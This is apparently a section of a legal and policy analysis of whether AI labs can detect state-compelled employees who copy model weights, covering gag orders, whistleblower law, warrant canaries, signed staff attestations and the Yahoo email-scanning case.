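A reporting rule is a term of employment that requires staff to tell the company about any approach or demand by a state. A lab might adopt one to make the third premise of the pessimistic argument false, namely that a compelled employee obeys by helping the state and keeping quiet about it. But the rule can't override a valid gag from the lab's own government, and the lab may have no right to punish someone who stayed silent because of one.

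### When the rule meets a gag

Courts in Britain and the United States don't enforce a promise to commit a crime. In the leading English case, Patel v Mirza (2016), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether enforcing a claim would harm the integrity of the legal system, partly by considering the purpose of the law that the claimant or defendant would be breaking. Section 132 of the Investigatory Powers Act exists to keep warrants secret, so a lab that sued an engineer for hiding one would almost certainly lose.

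It would also be risky for a company to dismiss an engineer for keeping quiet when the law required it. In Morrish v Henlys (1973), an English court found that a company had unfairly dismissed a driver who wouldn't go along with false entries in its fuel records. California's Supreme Court held in Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield (1980) that employees can sue a company that fires them for refusing to commit a crime. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code also forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in breaking state or federal law. An engineer under a federal gag could rely on both California rules.

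The help often has legal protection as well. A British equipment interference warrant makes the conduct it covers lawful. In the United States, FISA bars lawsuits against anyone, including an employee, for giving the help that a surveillance court order requires. Australia's Part 15 protects a provider's staff from civil liability when they help it comply with a notice. A lab therefore couldn't expect to recover damages from an engineer who copied its weights under a valid order.

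These immunities don't guarantee that she keeps her job. Suppose a London lab finds the copied files and asks her to explain, and she says nothing because of the warrant. An English tribunal judges a dismissal for misconduct largely by what the employer reasonably believed after a reasonable investigation, so the lab might dismiss her fairly without learning the truth. In California, most employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. She would have to show that her employer fired her for obeying the law, which is difficult if it didn't know about the order.

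A secrecy duty under foreign law is different because American law doesn't forbid an engineer in San Francisco to tell her lab what a Chinese officer asked of her, so the lab can require her to report it. Under Ralli Brothers (1920), English courts won't normally enforce a duty to do something in a country where it is illegal. That might protect an employee who would have to report from Beijing, but it helps one who is back in London less.

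She may still decide not to report, because the lab can't protect her from prosecution on her next visit or protect her parents from pressure. But the Chinese request gives her no immunity if she takes the files in America, where stealing trade secrets for a foreign state is a serious federal crime. Under American law, it is much safer for her to tell the lab before she copies anything.

### Why whistleblower laws don't lift the gag

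California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who raise safety concerns with the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Because the law mentions managers, an engineer might assume that it lets her tell hers about a secret order.

SB 53 bars a developer from punishing an employee for a protected disclosure, but it gives her no defence to a federal charge if she reports a secret government demand, and a state law couldn't override a federal gag anyway. To be protected, her report would also have to concern a catastrophic danger from the developer's activities or a breach of SB 53 by the developer, and a government's demand for the weights is neither. The law covers only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers with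 access to weights.

SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. An engineer compelled to help a state would still breach a secrecy duty by reporting the demand there, even anonymously.

Under section 43B of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a disclosure isn't protected whistleblowing if the person commits an offence by making it. The engineer would do better to take her complaint to an oversight body that the secrecy law allows her to tell.

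### What a reporting rule can reach

A reporting rule works best when no legal order exists. Staff can report a recruiter who offers money for "market research", an official who threatens a relative's business, or a stranger who claims to work for an intelligence agency. RAND describes how a recruiter may persuade an employee to copy one apparently harmless file, then threaten to turn the employee in unless they continue. The lab is more likely to hear about this if its rule promises leniency to anyone who reports early.

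Some official demands carry no gag either. The engineer can normally report a federal grand jury subpoena or an Australian order under section 3LA, and she can report most border searches. RAND cites Sidd Bikkannavar, an American employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom US border officers detained on his return from Chile and pressured into letting them search his NASA-issued phone. A lab would want to hear about such a search the same day so it could cut off the device's access.

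A rule may also lead staff to report a first contact, before officials serve anything. If two officers ask an engineer for a chat next week and mention no warrant or notice, she can usually tell her employer, which can then send her to a lawyer before the meeting. But officials can easily prevent this by arriving with the order or, in Britain, by mentioning the warrant in their first sentence. In Australia, even a voluntary request under Part 15 is secret.

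Invalid demands are harder to deal with because the engineer has to recognise that they are invalid. A forged British warrant creates no secrecy duty, since there is no real warrant to protect. If she honestly but wrongly believes that a real equipment interference warrant is forged, she may still have a defence, but few people would want to rely on it at a jury trial.

The reporting rule can't apply to a valid order that forbids staff to tell their employer. A British equipment interference warrant is the clearest example, and an Australian computer access warrant has much the same effect. An American FISA order probably does too, unless the agents agree that somebody at the lab may know.

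### A rule with an exception for secrecy laws

The simplest rule requires staff to report every government approach "unless the law forbids it". The exception keeps the lab from requiring staff to break the law, but it also exempts the employees the lab most needs to hear from. An engineer who has not been approached and one who is legally barred from reporting an approach both stay silent, so the lab can't tell them apart.

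The exception also leaves her to interpret the law, possibly while an officer is telling her what it means. ODNI's *Personnel Security*, a collection of guidance, warns that people often hesitate or report nothing when reporting requires a judgement call. It addresses this with a short list of serious behaviours that people can report with little or no speculation.

A lab could follow that advice by listing the events staff must report, such as a visit from anyone who claims to represent a government. The rule should also explain that an official's request for discretion isn't necessarily a legal ban. Staff could ask the officer which law requires secrecy and write down the answer. This would stop an officer from silencing staff without legal authority, but it wouldn't override a valid gag.

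### A lawyer who works for the employee

A lab can pay an outside lawyer to advise any employee who receives a government demand, but the employee must be the client. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may take payment from somebody else only if the client consents, the payer doesn't interfere and the client's information stays confidential. English solicitors also owe their clients confidentiality, whoever pays. The lawyer may therefore advise the employee but not tell the lab about the demand.

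The lab can still benefit from paying for legal advice it will never see. The lawyer can check whether an order is genuine and can ask the agency or a court to narrow it. In London, the lawyer can tell her that the warrant probably doesn't oblige her to copy anything. If she then refuses, half of the third premise is false and the weights stay where they are, even though the lab never finds out that anyone asked for them.

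An invoice for advice on a secret warrant would reveal what the employee must keep secret, and even a charge for an unexplained call might make the lab suspicious. A fixed annual fee avoids this, especially if staff can also ask the lawyer ordinary questions about visas or employment contracts. The lawyer shouldn't work for the lab on related matters, because a solicitor advising both would have to withhold important information from the lab.

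A rule that staff call a lawyer about government demands is weaker for FISA orders, because the lawyer may need a security clearance before seeing the papers. It could endanger staff in China, where the statutes have no exception for legal advice. It also depends on staff calling before they comply, so the lawyer has to answer the phone at night and at weekends.

### Asking the authority for permission

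A lab could also give all staff a standing instruction that if an official tells them to keep a demand secret from the company, they should ask that official in writing for permission to tell a named company officer. The request doesn't break the gag because it goes only to people who already know the secret.

In Britain, either the agency or a Judicial Commissioner can agree to a disclosure about a warrant. The FBI's director can allow a disclosure about a national security letter. The instruction fits Australia less well because only the provider can apply for permission under Part 15. If an agency has given the notice to the lab, the lab's legal department can apply on the engineer's behalf.

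The weakness of this instruction is that the authority can refuse. It may not have to give her a reason or answer by a deadline, and an agency that bypassed the lab on purpose will probably say no. The instruction is still worth having because some officials demand silence out of habit. They may not object to one discreet person knowing, particularly someone with a security clearance, and may decide that dealing with the lab directly would be easier.

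The lab should name at least two officers, in case one of them is the suspect. An officer who is allowed to know will probably be gagged too and unable to brief the chief executive. The lab has still found out by the standard used here, as long as that officer has authority over its security.

If a lab used monthly attestations to ask every employee whether an authority had refused such a request, an honest "yes" could itself break the gag.

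### What the lab's own lawyers may learn

Staff can always tell the lab's general counsel about government approaches that carry no gag, and counsel can teach staff what the secrecy laws require. Whether the engineer can show counsel a gagged demand depends on the country. She can show counsel a national security letter, and probably an Australian Part 15 notice. She could show counsel a British warrant only under an untested reading of the legal-advice exception. Before showing counsel a FISA order, she should get the government's agreement or consult a security-cleared lawyer of her own.

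Staff can ask counsel how equipment interference warrants work without revealing anything, but a more specific question could disclose a good deal, even if it is phrased as a hypothetical. An example is asking what to do if two officers came on Tuesday with a warrant for the weights.

The general counsel represents the company, not the engineer. In Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company's attorney-client privilege can cover what its employees tell its lawyers. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can later waive it without the engineer's consent. Counsel would normally pass important news to management, but a gag may prevent that. The lab's head of security could then be unaware that the state wants its weights, even though a senior lawyer at the lab knows.

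### Reporting rules for American contractors

The US government imposes reporting rules on companies that do classified work, which could include an AI lab with a defence contract. *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires such a company to make sure its cleared employees know what to report to its facility security officer. The company must tell its supervising agency about any contact suggesting that an intelligence service "of another country" may be trying to exploit a cleared employee. It must also send the FBI a written report if it learns of possible espionage at any of its sites.

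Employees with security clearances also have personal duties under SEAD 3, a directive that the director of national intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent (2017). They must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service to the agency that sponsors their clearance. They generally need approval for private trips abroad and must report details of those trips, including suspicious events and any trouble with foreign police or customs.

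If the engineer who flies home to see her parents had a clearance, SEAD 3 would require her to submit her itinerary before leaving and report the officers' visit when she returned. The directive makes no exception for foreign secrecy duties, and she could lose her clearance if she kept quiet. She would also have to report attempts to coerce her, but only if they were aimed at obtaining classified information or other information that the law specifically protects from disclosure. A lab's weights are normally trade secrets, so the duty to report foreign intelligence contacts is more useful.

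These rules do little about orders from the American government itself, because a regulation can't override FISA's secrecy requirement and the current rules are mainly about foreign services and unauthorised access. The regulation mentions efforts by "any individual, regardless of nationality" to elicit information from a cleared employee, which could literally include an FBI agent. *Reporting Suspicious Contacts*, older guidance from the Defense Security Service, covered known or suspected intelligence officers "from any country". The engineer would have to report an impostor with a forged FISA order, but might not be able to tell that it was forged.

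### How fully people report

Workers with security clearances often fail to report what they should. According to ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, the US defence department's automated record checks produced about 190,000 alerts in the 2022 financial year, and roughly 110,000 of them (58%) concerned issues that nobody had reported. The checks still turn up previously unknown information, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

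Contractors' employees seem to behave similarly. ClearanceJobs Blog's *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders* says that continuous vetting raised 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractor staff in part of the 2021 financial year. Staff had not reported 8,000 cases beforehand, which is 42% if the figure counts alerts and 57% if it counts people. Most of the alerts concerned crime or money, which people have their own reasons to hide.

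*Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) found even larger gaps. Researchers at PERSEREC, the defence department's personnel security research centre, checked whether recorded serious events, such as arrests and positive drug tests, had matching reports in the department's security system. Between 65% and 99% of the events had no matching report, depending on the type of event and how loosely the researchers matched the records.

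Those percentages don't show how often individuals conceal things. Laboratories send positive drug tests to the person's command within six days, yet 91% to 98% of the tests had no matching security report, which means somebody in authority had received the information and hadn't entered it. Only about 7,400 of the roughly 200,000 people in the sample were contractors, so the study is also weak evidence about private companies.

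None of these figures measures how often people report pressure from a state. Dickerhoof and colleagues point out that a failure to report blackmail is hard to detect because no database records the blackmail. The same is true of a secret order. But if many people don't report an arrest when the rules require it and their clearance is at stake, a lab shouldn't expect full reports of frightening visits from officials. It should expect even less from someone who faces prison for speaking. The evidence therefore mostly favours the third premise.

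Better training might help with approaches that staff are free to report. Experts whom PERSEREC (2019) interviewed for another study recommended clearer policies and practice with realistic scenarios. Some also wanted more accountability for people who fail to report. A lab can hold staff accountable for this only when no valid gag requires them to stay silent.

Reports may also go in only one direction. Contractors advise the US government on security through a committee called NISPPAC. Its minutes from March 2026 record an industry complaint that a policy on shared insider-threat information had been stuck for over three years (NISPPAC, 2026). ODNI replied that the policy was in the final stages before signature.

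### What lab frameworks say about compelled staff

The labs' published safety frameworks don't offer a plan for an employee under a lawful secret order. Anthropic's security standard excludes state-compromised insiders, a category broad enough to include such an employee, but it treats her as a threat outside the standard rather than as someone the company might help. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set security requirements for dangerous models but don't discuss legally compelled staff. Google DeepMind's recommended security levels refer to RAND's scale, so any gap in RAND's list of threats also affects Google DeepMind's framework.

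RAND has no separate entry for an employee whom a government lawfully orders to help in secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* classes threats of legal harm to a person as extortion, and its entries on legal leverage and approved access concern the organisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal a discovery and adds seduction, former employees and casual conversation to the human methods, but it doesn't cover such orders separately either. A lab that treats such an order as extortion may therefore tell the employee to report it at once, when reporting it could be a crime.

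RAND's recommendations would still help with the approaches that a reporting rule can cover. RAND's third security level for model weights includes a programme for reporting security risks, and the fourth adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. A lab could hire someone to pose as a recruiter with a generous offer and see which employees report it. It shouldn't have anyone pose as an FBI agent, because impersonating a federal officer is a crime.

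RAND suggests that labs may have to restrict researchers' travel at the highest levels of protection for discoveries. This could keep the engineer away from officers in her home country, but it would be a heavy burden on staff with family abroad. A briefing before each trip and a report of any suspicious events afterwards would burden them much less. SEAD 3 requires such reports from cleared staff and lets their agencies require the briefing. A lab could require both from all staff, regardless of nationality.

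## Warrant canaries and signed statements by individual staff

A warrant canary is a regularly repeated statement that its publisher has received no secret order. If the statement stops appearing, readers may conclude that an order has arrived. Warrant canaries are the most direct challenge to the fourth premise of the pessimistic argument, that no lawful statement or silence reveals the order.

Companies mostly use warrant canaries to warn their customers. That doesn't help an AI lab whose engineer is under a secret order the lab doesn't know about. The lab would need each employee to tell it regularly that they are under no such order, and to stop if that changes. The arguments about whether an employee could lawfully do this come from the debate about company canaries.

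### The legal theory in three steps

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) defends canaries, and EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* (2014) explains the theory behind them. It has three steps.

1. Before any order arrives, a company may truthfully say that it has received none.
2. A gag forbids the company to reveal an order, but it doesn't forbid the company to stop saying something.
3. The government can't force the company to repeat a statement that has become false.

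EFF defends publishing warrant canaries by pointing out that an American gag takes effect only when officials serve the order. That is right for a company that has never received one, but a company that has received any national security order must follow strict reporting rules. Australian law bans some warrant canaries even when they are true.

The second step is the weakest. If a company tells its readers that a missing sentence will mean an order, removing the sentence sends them a message, and a judge could well call that a disclosure. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) takes this view in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, where he called canaries a "high-school trick" that wouldn't fool judges for a minute. *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you*, by the blogger technicallyprivate, quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of Signal, who said in 2014 that every lawyer he and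 his colleagues had consulted thought a canary would not work. Neither Schneier nor Marlinspike is a lawyer, but their objection is strong.

The US government defends gags on national security letters partly by arguing that they suppress only information the government supplied. In *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, Wexler (2014) replied that a company with a canary was already speaking before the FBI contacted it, so the gag interrupts speech the company began on its own. This is true, but the argument is weakest when the company stops publishing the canary, which is when the company most needs it. The only new thing readers learn then is that an order exists, and that information did come from the government.

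The third step has the best legal support. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, usually prevents the government from making people say things. For example, a court held that New Hampshire could not make its citizens display "Live Free or Die" on their number plates. When EFF launched a project to track canaries in 2015, it knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech. Courts that have let the government require a statement, such as a warning on a cigarette packet, have tended to insist that it be true.

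Wexler argued that an order to keep publishing a false canary should face strict scrutiny, the test under which the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But she thought courts would probably allow compelled false canaries if they applied their most demanding tests to the gags themselves and still upheld them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has done something close to that. It applies strict scrutiny to gags on national security letters and has upheld the statute behind them.

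A company could still argue that an order to lie is worse than an order to keep quiet, because customers may rely on the lie. No American court appears to have decided the point. EFF advises a company that receives a gagged order to ask a court for a ruling, and to publish each canary at least a few months after the period it covers so that the court has time to rule. A company that follows this advice may therefore warn readers only months after the order arrived.

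### Bands that start at zero

American companies may report the national security orders they receive only in wide ranges. Until 2014 the government treated even the totals as classified. It relaxed this policy after Edward Snowden leaked documents about its surveillance, and in 2015 Congress wrote four options into law. A company can publish:

- a report every six months that separates the main types of order, in bands of 1,000;
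- a report every six months with a similar breakdown, in bands of 500;
- a report every six months on all orders combined, in bands of 250;
- a yearly report on all orders combined, in bands of 100.

The lowest band on every reporting scale begins at zero. The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) gives the example of a company that has received a few FISA orders but no national security letters. Under the second reporting option, the company must report that it received between 0 and 499 letters, and it may not say that it received none. A company that has received one kind of order therefore can't publish a canary about the others.

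Twitter wanted to report more precise figures. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the second half of 2013. The draft included exact totals, with "zero" where that was true, and narrower ranges that began at 1. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, and Twitter sued that October. Brett Max Kaufman, writing on the legal site Just Security, read the suit as an attempt to establish a right to publish a canary.

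Twitter lost in March 2023, almost nine years after it submitted the draft. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny but upheld the FBI's redactions, mainly because of classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to see. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. EFF called the decision "a new low in judicial deference" to the government on national security.

The judges didn't have to decide whether the government can compel a false canary, since nobody had ordered Twitter to publish one. But they accepted the FBI's argument that precise figures would show adversaries which services were safe to use. One of the facts the FBI wanted to hide was whether a company had received a particular type of order at all, which is what a canary is designed to reveal. A future court could use the same reasoning to justify an order to keep publishing a canary.

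The bands also weaken the government's case. A company that has received no orders has no duty to use them and can report zero. If it later receives an order, the law allows it to report "0–249" instead, and attentive readers will notice the change. The image-sharing company Pinterest appears to have done this in 2015. So the fourth premise is doubtful for orders served on American companies, because Congress has authorised a statement that can reveal an order. The signal is less clear from a company that used the bands from the start, since "0–249" is also true of a company with no orders.

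### Canaries in Britain, Australia and China

Section 132 of the Investigatory Powers Act prohibits disclosing the existence of a warrant but not its absence, so a British company without a warrant can publish a canary saying so. Removing the canary after a warrant arrives is harder to defend, because the Act allows people to disclose information about warrants in general, and the removal concerns a particular company. British judges also have no First Amendment to apply, and the Human Rights Act protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary for national security. No British court seems to have ruled on a canary.

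A company may also hint at a secret order by changing its product. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from users in Britain, two weeks after the Washington Post reported that ministers had secretly ordered the company to provide access to encrypted data. Apple did not confirm receiving an order. The withdrawal was easy to interpret only because somebody had already leaked the story.

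In Australia, the first step of the theory fails for several kinds of order. The best-known example is the journalist information warrant, which agencies need before they search a journalist's telephone and internet records to identify a source. Under the interception law published by the Australian Government (2026), anyone who reveals the "existence or nonexistence" of such a warrant can face two years in prison. A newspaper that truthfully announced each month that no such warrant existed for its reporters would commit a crime.

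The same Act applies this ban, in the same words, to ordinary authorisations to obtain communications records, though people often describe it as a special rule about journalists. The exceptions for these authorisations mostly serve official purposes, and none lets a company reassure its customers. Open University's *Resisting Access Requests*, a page of course material, warns software developers that canaries rely on a right to stay silent that doesn't apply to several types of Australian warrant.

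The secrecy offence for technical assistance and capability notices, which an AI lab is more likely to encounter, has the same problem. However, zero is arguably a total, so the exception for six-monthly totals might let a lab publish a company-wide canary covering six months at a time. Australian agencies also have less scope to demand a false canary, because the text of the law published by the Australian Government (2025) excludes "making a false or misleading statement" from the listed ways to conceal an operation. The list isn't exhaustive, so the exclusion is strong evidence of what Parliament intended but not a complete ban.

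China has no comparable debate, and a canary would be little use there. A state security officer can ask for help without issuing any document, so "we have received no order" could remain true while an engineer copies files every week. If the statement also covered informal requests, the officer could tell the engineer to keep making it, and she would have no constitutional court to protect her. If she stopped sending it to a parent company abroad, prosecutors might also accuse her of supplying intelligence to foreigners.

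### What happened to real canaries

In *The NSA Has Not Been Here*, Gilens (2014) described a canary as a company's declaration that it has never received a national security order, and whose disappearance the public can interpret. Since then, the public has often been unable to tell what a canary's disappearance meant.

Riseup, an email provider for activists, is the clearest success. It didn't renew its canary when it was due in the autumn of 2016, and users correctly suspected a secret order. In February 2017 Riseup explained that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, one about an extortion ring that knocked websites offline and the other about ransomware. A gag order had prevented it from saying so earlier. The lapse didn't reveal whom the FBI was investigating, however, and many users had feared surveillance of political activists. Riseup later replaced the canary with a narrower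 one.

Apple's canary probably produced a false alarm. Apple had regularly stated that it had never received an order under section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand "any tangible thing". In September 2014 the statement disappeared, and observers speculated that Apple had received a secret order. Wexler thought Apple had probably just changed the format of its reports.

The reason Reddit's canary disappeared remains unclear. The discussion site said in its report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. It left this statement out of its next report, published in March 2016. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said he had been advised not to comment either way. Schneier wrote that Reddit had received a national security letter. That was a reasonable guess, but the missing statement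 had also covered other kinds of order. He also pointed out that nobody outside could tell whether the letter affected one user or millions.

The warrant canary of SpiderOak, an online backup company, disappeared in August 2018, and the company then said that it had only changed the format. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, concluded that no one knew whether the company was hiding an order or had misunderstood how a canary works.

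EFF and several partners ran Canary Watch, which listed warrant canaries and recorded changes to them. It began with 11 canaries and had almost 70 when it closed in May 2016. EFF reported that companies often updated their canaries days or weeks late, moved them to new addresses or altered the wording slightly. Some canaries disappeared and returned unchanged. Pinterest's change from "0" to "0–249" strongly implied an order, but EFF concluded that nobody could know for certain what a changed canary meant while the gags remained in force.

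A company can also send a signal by closing. Ladar Levison shut down his encrypted email service, Lavabit, after receiving secret orders for customer data, and posted a message complaining that the law did not let him explain why. Journalists guessed the reason, although they couldn't tell which power the government had used. An engineer under a secret order could send a similar signal by resigning. Her manager would probably assume she had found a better job, but she would lose access to the weights.

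### What AI labs publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government demands for user data, but neither appears to publish a canary. Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, has reported the number of national security letters it receives in ranges since 2013. A lab with hundreds of millions of users may already have received a national security order. If so, the American reporting rules would prevent it from publishing a canary about such orders.

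Transparency reports contain almost no information about compelled staff, because they cover only demands that the company knows about, and most of those concern customers' accounts. If the government served a FISA order on an engineer alone, the lab's figures wouldn't change.

The storage company rsync.net tried to cover staff in an early canary, which stated that nobody had ever served a warrant on the company or its "principals or employees". The company could know this only if its employees could tell it. An employee under a valid gag could not, so the statement might have stayed on the website after it became false. To make such a claim responsibly, a company would need a separate signal from each person.

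### Statements signed by each person

Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, comes close to this model. Every few months, members of its security team publish a canary saying that nobody has served them with a warrant concerning the project, for example to hand over the keys that authenticate its software or to insert a backdoor. Each member signs the file separately with a personal cryptographic key, so a missing signature would show who had not signed, and one member can't sign for another without stealing their key.

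The canary also gives a date by which the next one should appear. It includes recent news headlines and other data that nobody could have known in advance, so the team can't prepare a year's worth of statements at once. The developers warn that the scheme isn't infallible, because somebody could force them to sign a false statement.

An AI lab could adapt this by asking everyone with access to model weights to sign a monthly statement such as "In the past month, no government has required or asked me to give secret help involving this company's systems." An engineer legally bound to secrecy would leave it unsigned and say nothing. Unlike the Qubes canary, this statement would go only to the employer.

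In the United States, an engineer under a FISA order could argue, as a company could, that the government can't make her lie. The government would answer that her duty to help in a way that protects secrecy includes behaving normally, and that signing the form is normal behaviour. Nobody knows which argument a court would accept.

The 2015 reporting law may give her a better option. It applies to any "person" subject to a gag that accompanies a FISA order or national security letter. Read literally, this includes an individual engineer, who could publicly report that she had received between 0 and 249 national security orders in the past six months. Her manager could easily infer that she had received one. The government would argue that Congress meant these reporting ranges for companies with customers, so she should get a ruling from the surveillance court before publishing a report.

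In Britain, the engineer probably has no duty to carry out an equipment interference warrant, so the agency would find it hard to argue that she must sign a false statement to support it. Leaving the form blank could still count as disclosing the warrant. Her best defence would be that she commits the offence only if she knows she is breaching her duty of secrecy, and no court has said that leaving a form unsigned breaches it.

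An Australian lab should be more careful, because staff who attest that they know of no technical assistance notice reveal that none exists, which may itself be a crime. The exception for a provider's six-monthly totals does not cover a monthly statement by one programmer.

### How much a missing signature means

Even where the law allows signed statements, they are useful only if a missing signature is good evidence of compulsion. That depends on how often staff fail to sign for innocent reasons, such as holidays, illness, forgetfulness or a dislike of loyalty tests.

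Suppose that 200 employees must sign each month. Let *p* be the chance that a given person is compelled in that month, *c* the chance that a compelled person doesn't sign, and *i* the chance that anyone else doesn't sign. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

chance of compulsion, given no signature = (*p* × *c*) ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *i*)

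If *p* is 1 in 2,000, *c* is 50% and *i* is 2%, the numerator is 0.0005 × 0.5, or 0.00025. The denominator is 0.00025 + 0.9995 × 0.02, or about 0.0202. The result is 1.2%. About four people fail to sign each month, nearly all because they forgot or were away.

If innocent people fail to sign only 0.01% of the time, the same formula gives 71%. The lab would then see a missing signature about once every 14 months and would have good reason to take it seriously. The table also shows what happens if only 10% of compelled staff refuse to sign.

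| Innocent staff who don't sign | Compelled staff who don't sign | Missing signatures per month | Chance that a missing signature means compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 2% | 10% | 4.0 | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.07 | 71% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.03 | 33% |

These inputs are assumptions, and the first, a monthly chance of 1 in 2,000, is probably too high. It implies that a state compels somebody at this lab about every ten months. If the true figure were 1 in 20,000, or about one case every eight years, even the 71% would fall to 20%.

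It is also very hard to keep the rate of innocent lapses down to 0.01%, which allows one lapse among 200 people about every four years. The lab could exclude staff on leave, put the form on the login screen and send reminders, but one employee who refused on principle every month would raise the rate to fifty times that level.

Repeated absences are more informative than a single one. If innocent lapses are independent, only 0.04% of uncompelled staff miss two months in a row. If compelled staff who won't lie refuse to sign every time, a second consecutive missing signature raises the chance of compulsion from 1.2% to about 38%. The true figure would be lower, because long illnesses and principled refusals also make uncompelled staff miss consecutive months.

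A more reliable scheme also puts the engineer at greater risk in court. If a missing signature implies a 1.2% chance that she has received an order, her lawyer can argue that she revealed almost nothing. If it implies a 71% chance, a prosecutor can argue that she told her employer about the order by a method they both understood.

### Staff who sign falsely

A compelled engineer may sign anyway, either because she is afraid of drawing attention to herself or because the officers have read the form and told her to carry on as usual. If all compelled staff sign, the scheme detects none of them. If they skip the form just as often as their colleagues do, a missing signature doesn't change the odds that the person has been compelled.

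Signatures provide little reassurance either. On the original assumptions, a signature lowers the chance that a person is compelled from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 3,900. A lab that took a full set of signatures as proof that nobody was under orders would be worse off than a lab that had never asked for any.

Pressure to sign makes this worse. If managers question everyone who leaves the form blank, or treat it as misconduct, an engineer legally bound to secrecy has to choose between breaking the law and lying. Most would probably lie. The lab should therefore let staff decline without giving a reason, although more people would then decline for innocent reasons, making each missing signature less informative.

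The form may be more useful for foreign demands that staff can lawfully report, such as a Chinese officer's request to an engineer in San Francisco, because a monthly question gives her a regular chance to report the request. But it would not reduce any fear that might keep her quiet.

The lab could respond to a missing signature without asking why it was missing. For example, anyone who hadn't signed could lose unsupervised access to weights until the next month, with no mark on their record. If four of 200 people didn't sign each month, the inconvenience would be modest. This rule would make the weights harder to take even if the lab never learned that anyone was under orders, but it would also give officers a strong reason to make sure that the engineer signed.

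## Discovering the act instead of the order

A lab doesn't need a signal from the engineer if it can see what she does. Even if she never shows anyone the order, she usually has to open a file, run a command or change a program to carry it out, and computers keep records of these actions. The fifth premise of the pessimistic argument is that the act leaves nothing by which the employer could recognise it as compelled.

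Monitoring can reveal that somebody copied the weights, but not why. If two officers visited the engineer at home the night before, no server would record the visit. The premise could therefore be true even at a lab that notices every unauthorised copy.

### Compelled work as part of the job

Staff can do compelled work openly without their managers learning anything from it. At Vodafone, for example, staff who processed official demands had to keep the demands secret from their line managers, and directors knew little about particular demands. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) and the 2015 edition use the same wording on both points.

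A manager at such a company might see a cleared colleague using the interception system at midnight and think nothing of it, because that is her job. He would see much the same thing if she were also helping an agency that had no right to the data. Deutsche Telekom's *Transparency matters greatly to us* describes a partial remedy in which two employees always handle a surveillance measure and review each other's work. Both know about the demand, so the check doesn't rely on a manager who may not be told.

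In a small number of countries, no employee carries out the interception, so an employer cannot discover it by watching staff. Vodafone reported in 2015 that the law in those countries gives certain agencies a permanent direct link to its network, so it receives no demands for interception there. It urged governments to change such laws.

Vodafone's recent publications put more emphasis on supervision. Its web page *Challenges for operators* still says that these employees can't discuss any aspect of a demand or reveal whether one has arrived, but it no longer mentions line managers. According to the company's *Annual Report 2025*, the head of legal or head of corporate security in each operating company supervises the work. A Vodafone web page describes a line of oversight up to the group's board.

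This doesn't prove that the secrecy laws have loosened, because a head of security can check a team's training and procedures without seeing any demands, or may also hold a clearance. Vodafone's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring the effects on human rights is harder where the company isn't allowed to report the number of demands.

### The email scanner at Yahoo

In 2015, Yahoo's security team discovered compelled work without knowing what it was. According to Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016), which relied on unnamed former employees and another source, the US government sent Yahoo's legal team a classified directive to search all incoming email for a certain set of characters. Chief executive Marissa Mayer and other executives decided to comply, partly because they expected to lose in court. Yahoo had already lost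 a challenge, begun in 2007, to an earlier surveillance demand.

Mayer and Ron Bell, the general counsel, asked Yahoo's email engineers to write a program that would pick out matching messages and store them for remote retrieval. They didn't involve the security team, which found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and thought hackers had broken in.

A former employee gave more detail in The Intercept's *Government Spy Program Could Have Given a Hacker Access to All Email* (2016). The program looked to the team like a rootkit, software that gives an intruder hidden control of a computer. The team followed its usual procedure and opened a ticket in an internal tracking system. The email engineers would normally have had 24 to 48 hours to fix such a serious problem. The ticket then disappeared, and the former employee assumed that somebody had deleted it.

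A source told Motherboard that the warning reached Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, who found out that Yahoo had installed the program on purpose and spoke to management. The company then closed the issue so quickly that most of the security team never learned about it. Stamos resigned, and Reuters' sources said he told his staff that the decision had hurt users' security and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails.

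The accounts differ on how the scanning ended. Reuters' *Yahoo, ACLU Press U.S. to Disclose Secret Surveillance Orders* (2016) says Yahoo took the program down after the security team discovered it. The Intercept's source said some of the team learned the truth only months after the installation, too late to change anything.

### Yahoo's reply and the rival account

Yahoo first responded that it was a law-abiding company. It then called the Reuters report "misleading" and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". The present tense left open whether the scanning had existed in 2015, and Yahoo declined to answer when Reuters asked. Two weeks after the report, Bell publicly asked the director of national intelligence to confirm whether there was an order and, if so, to declassify it, because Yahoo was "unable to respond in detail".

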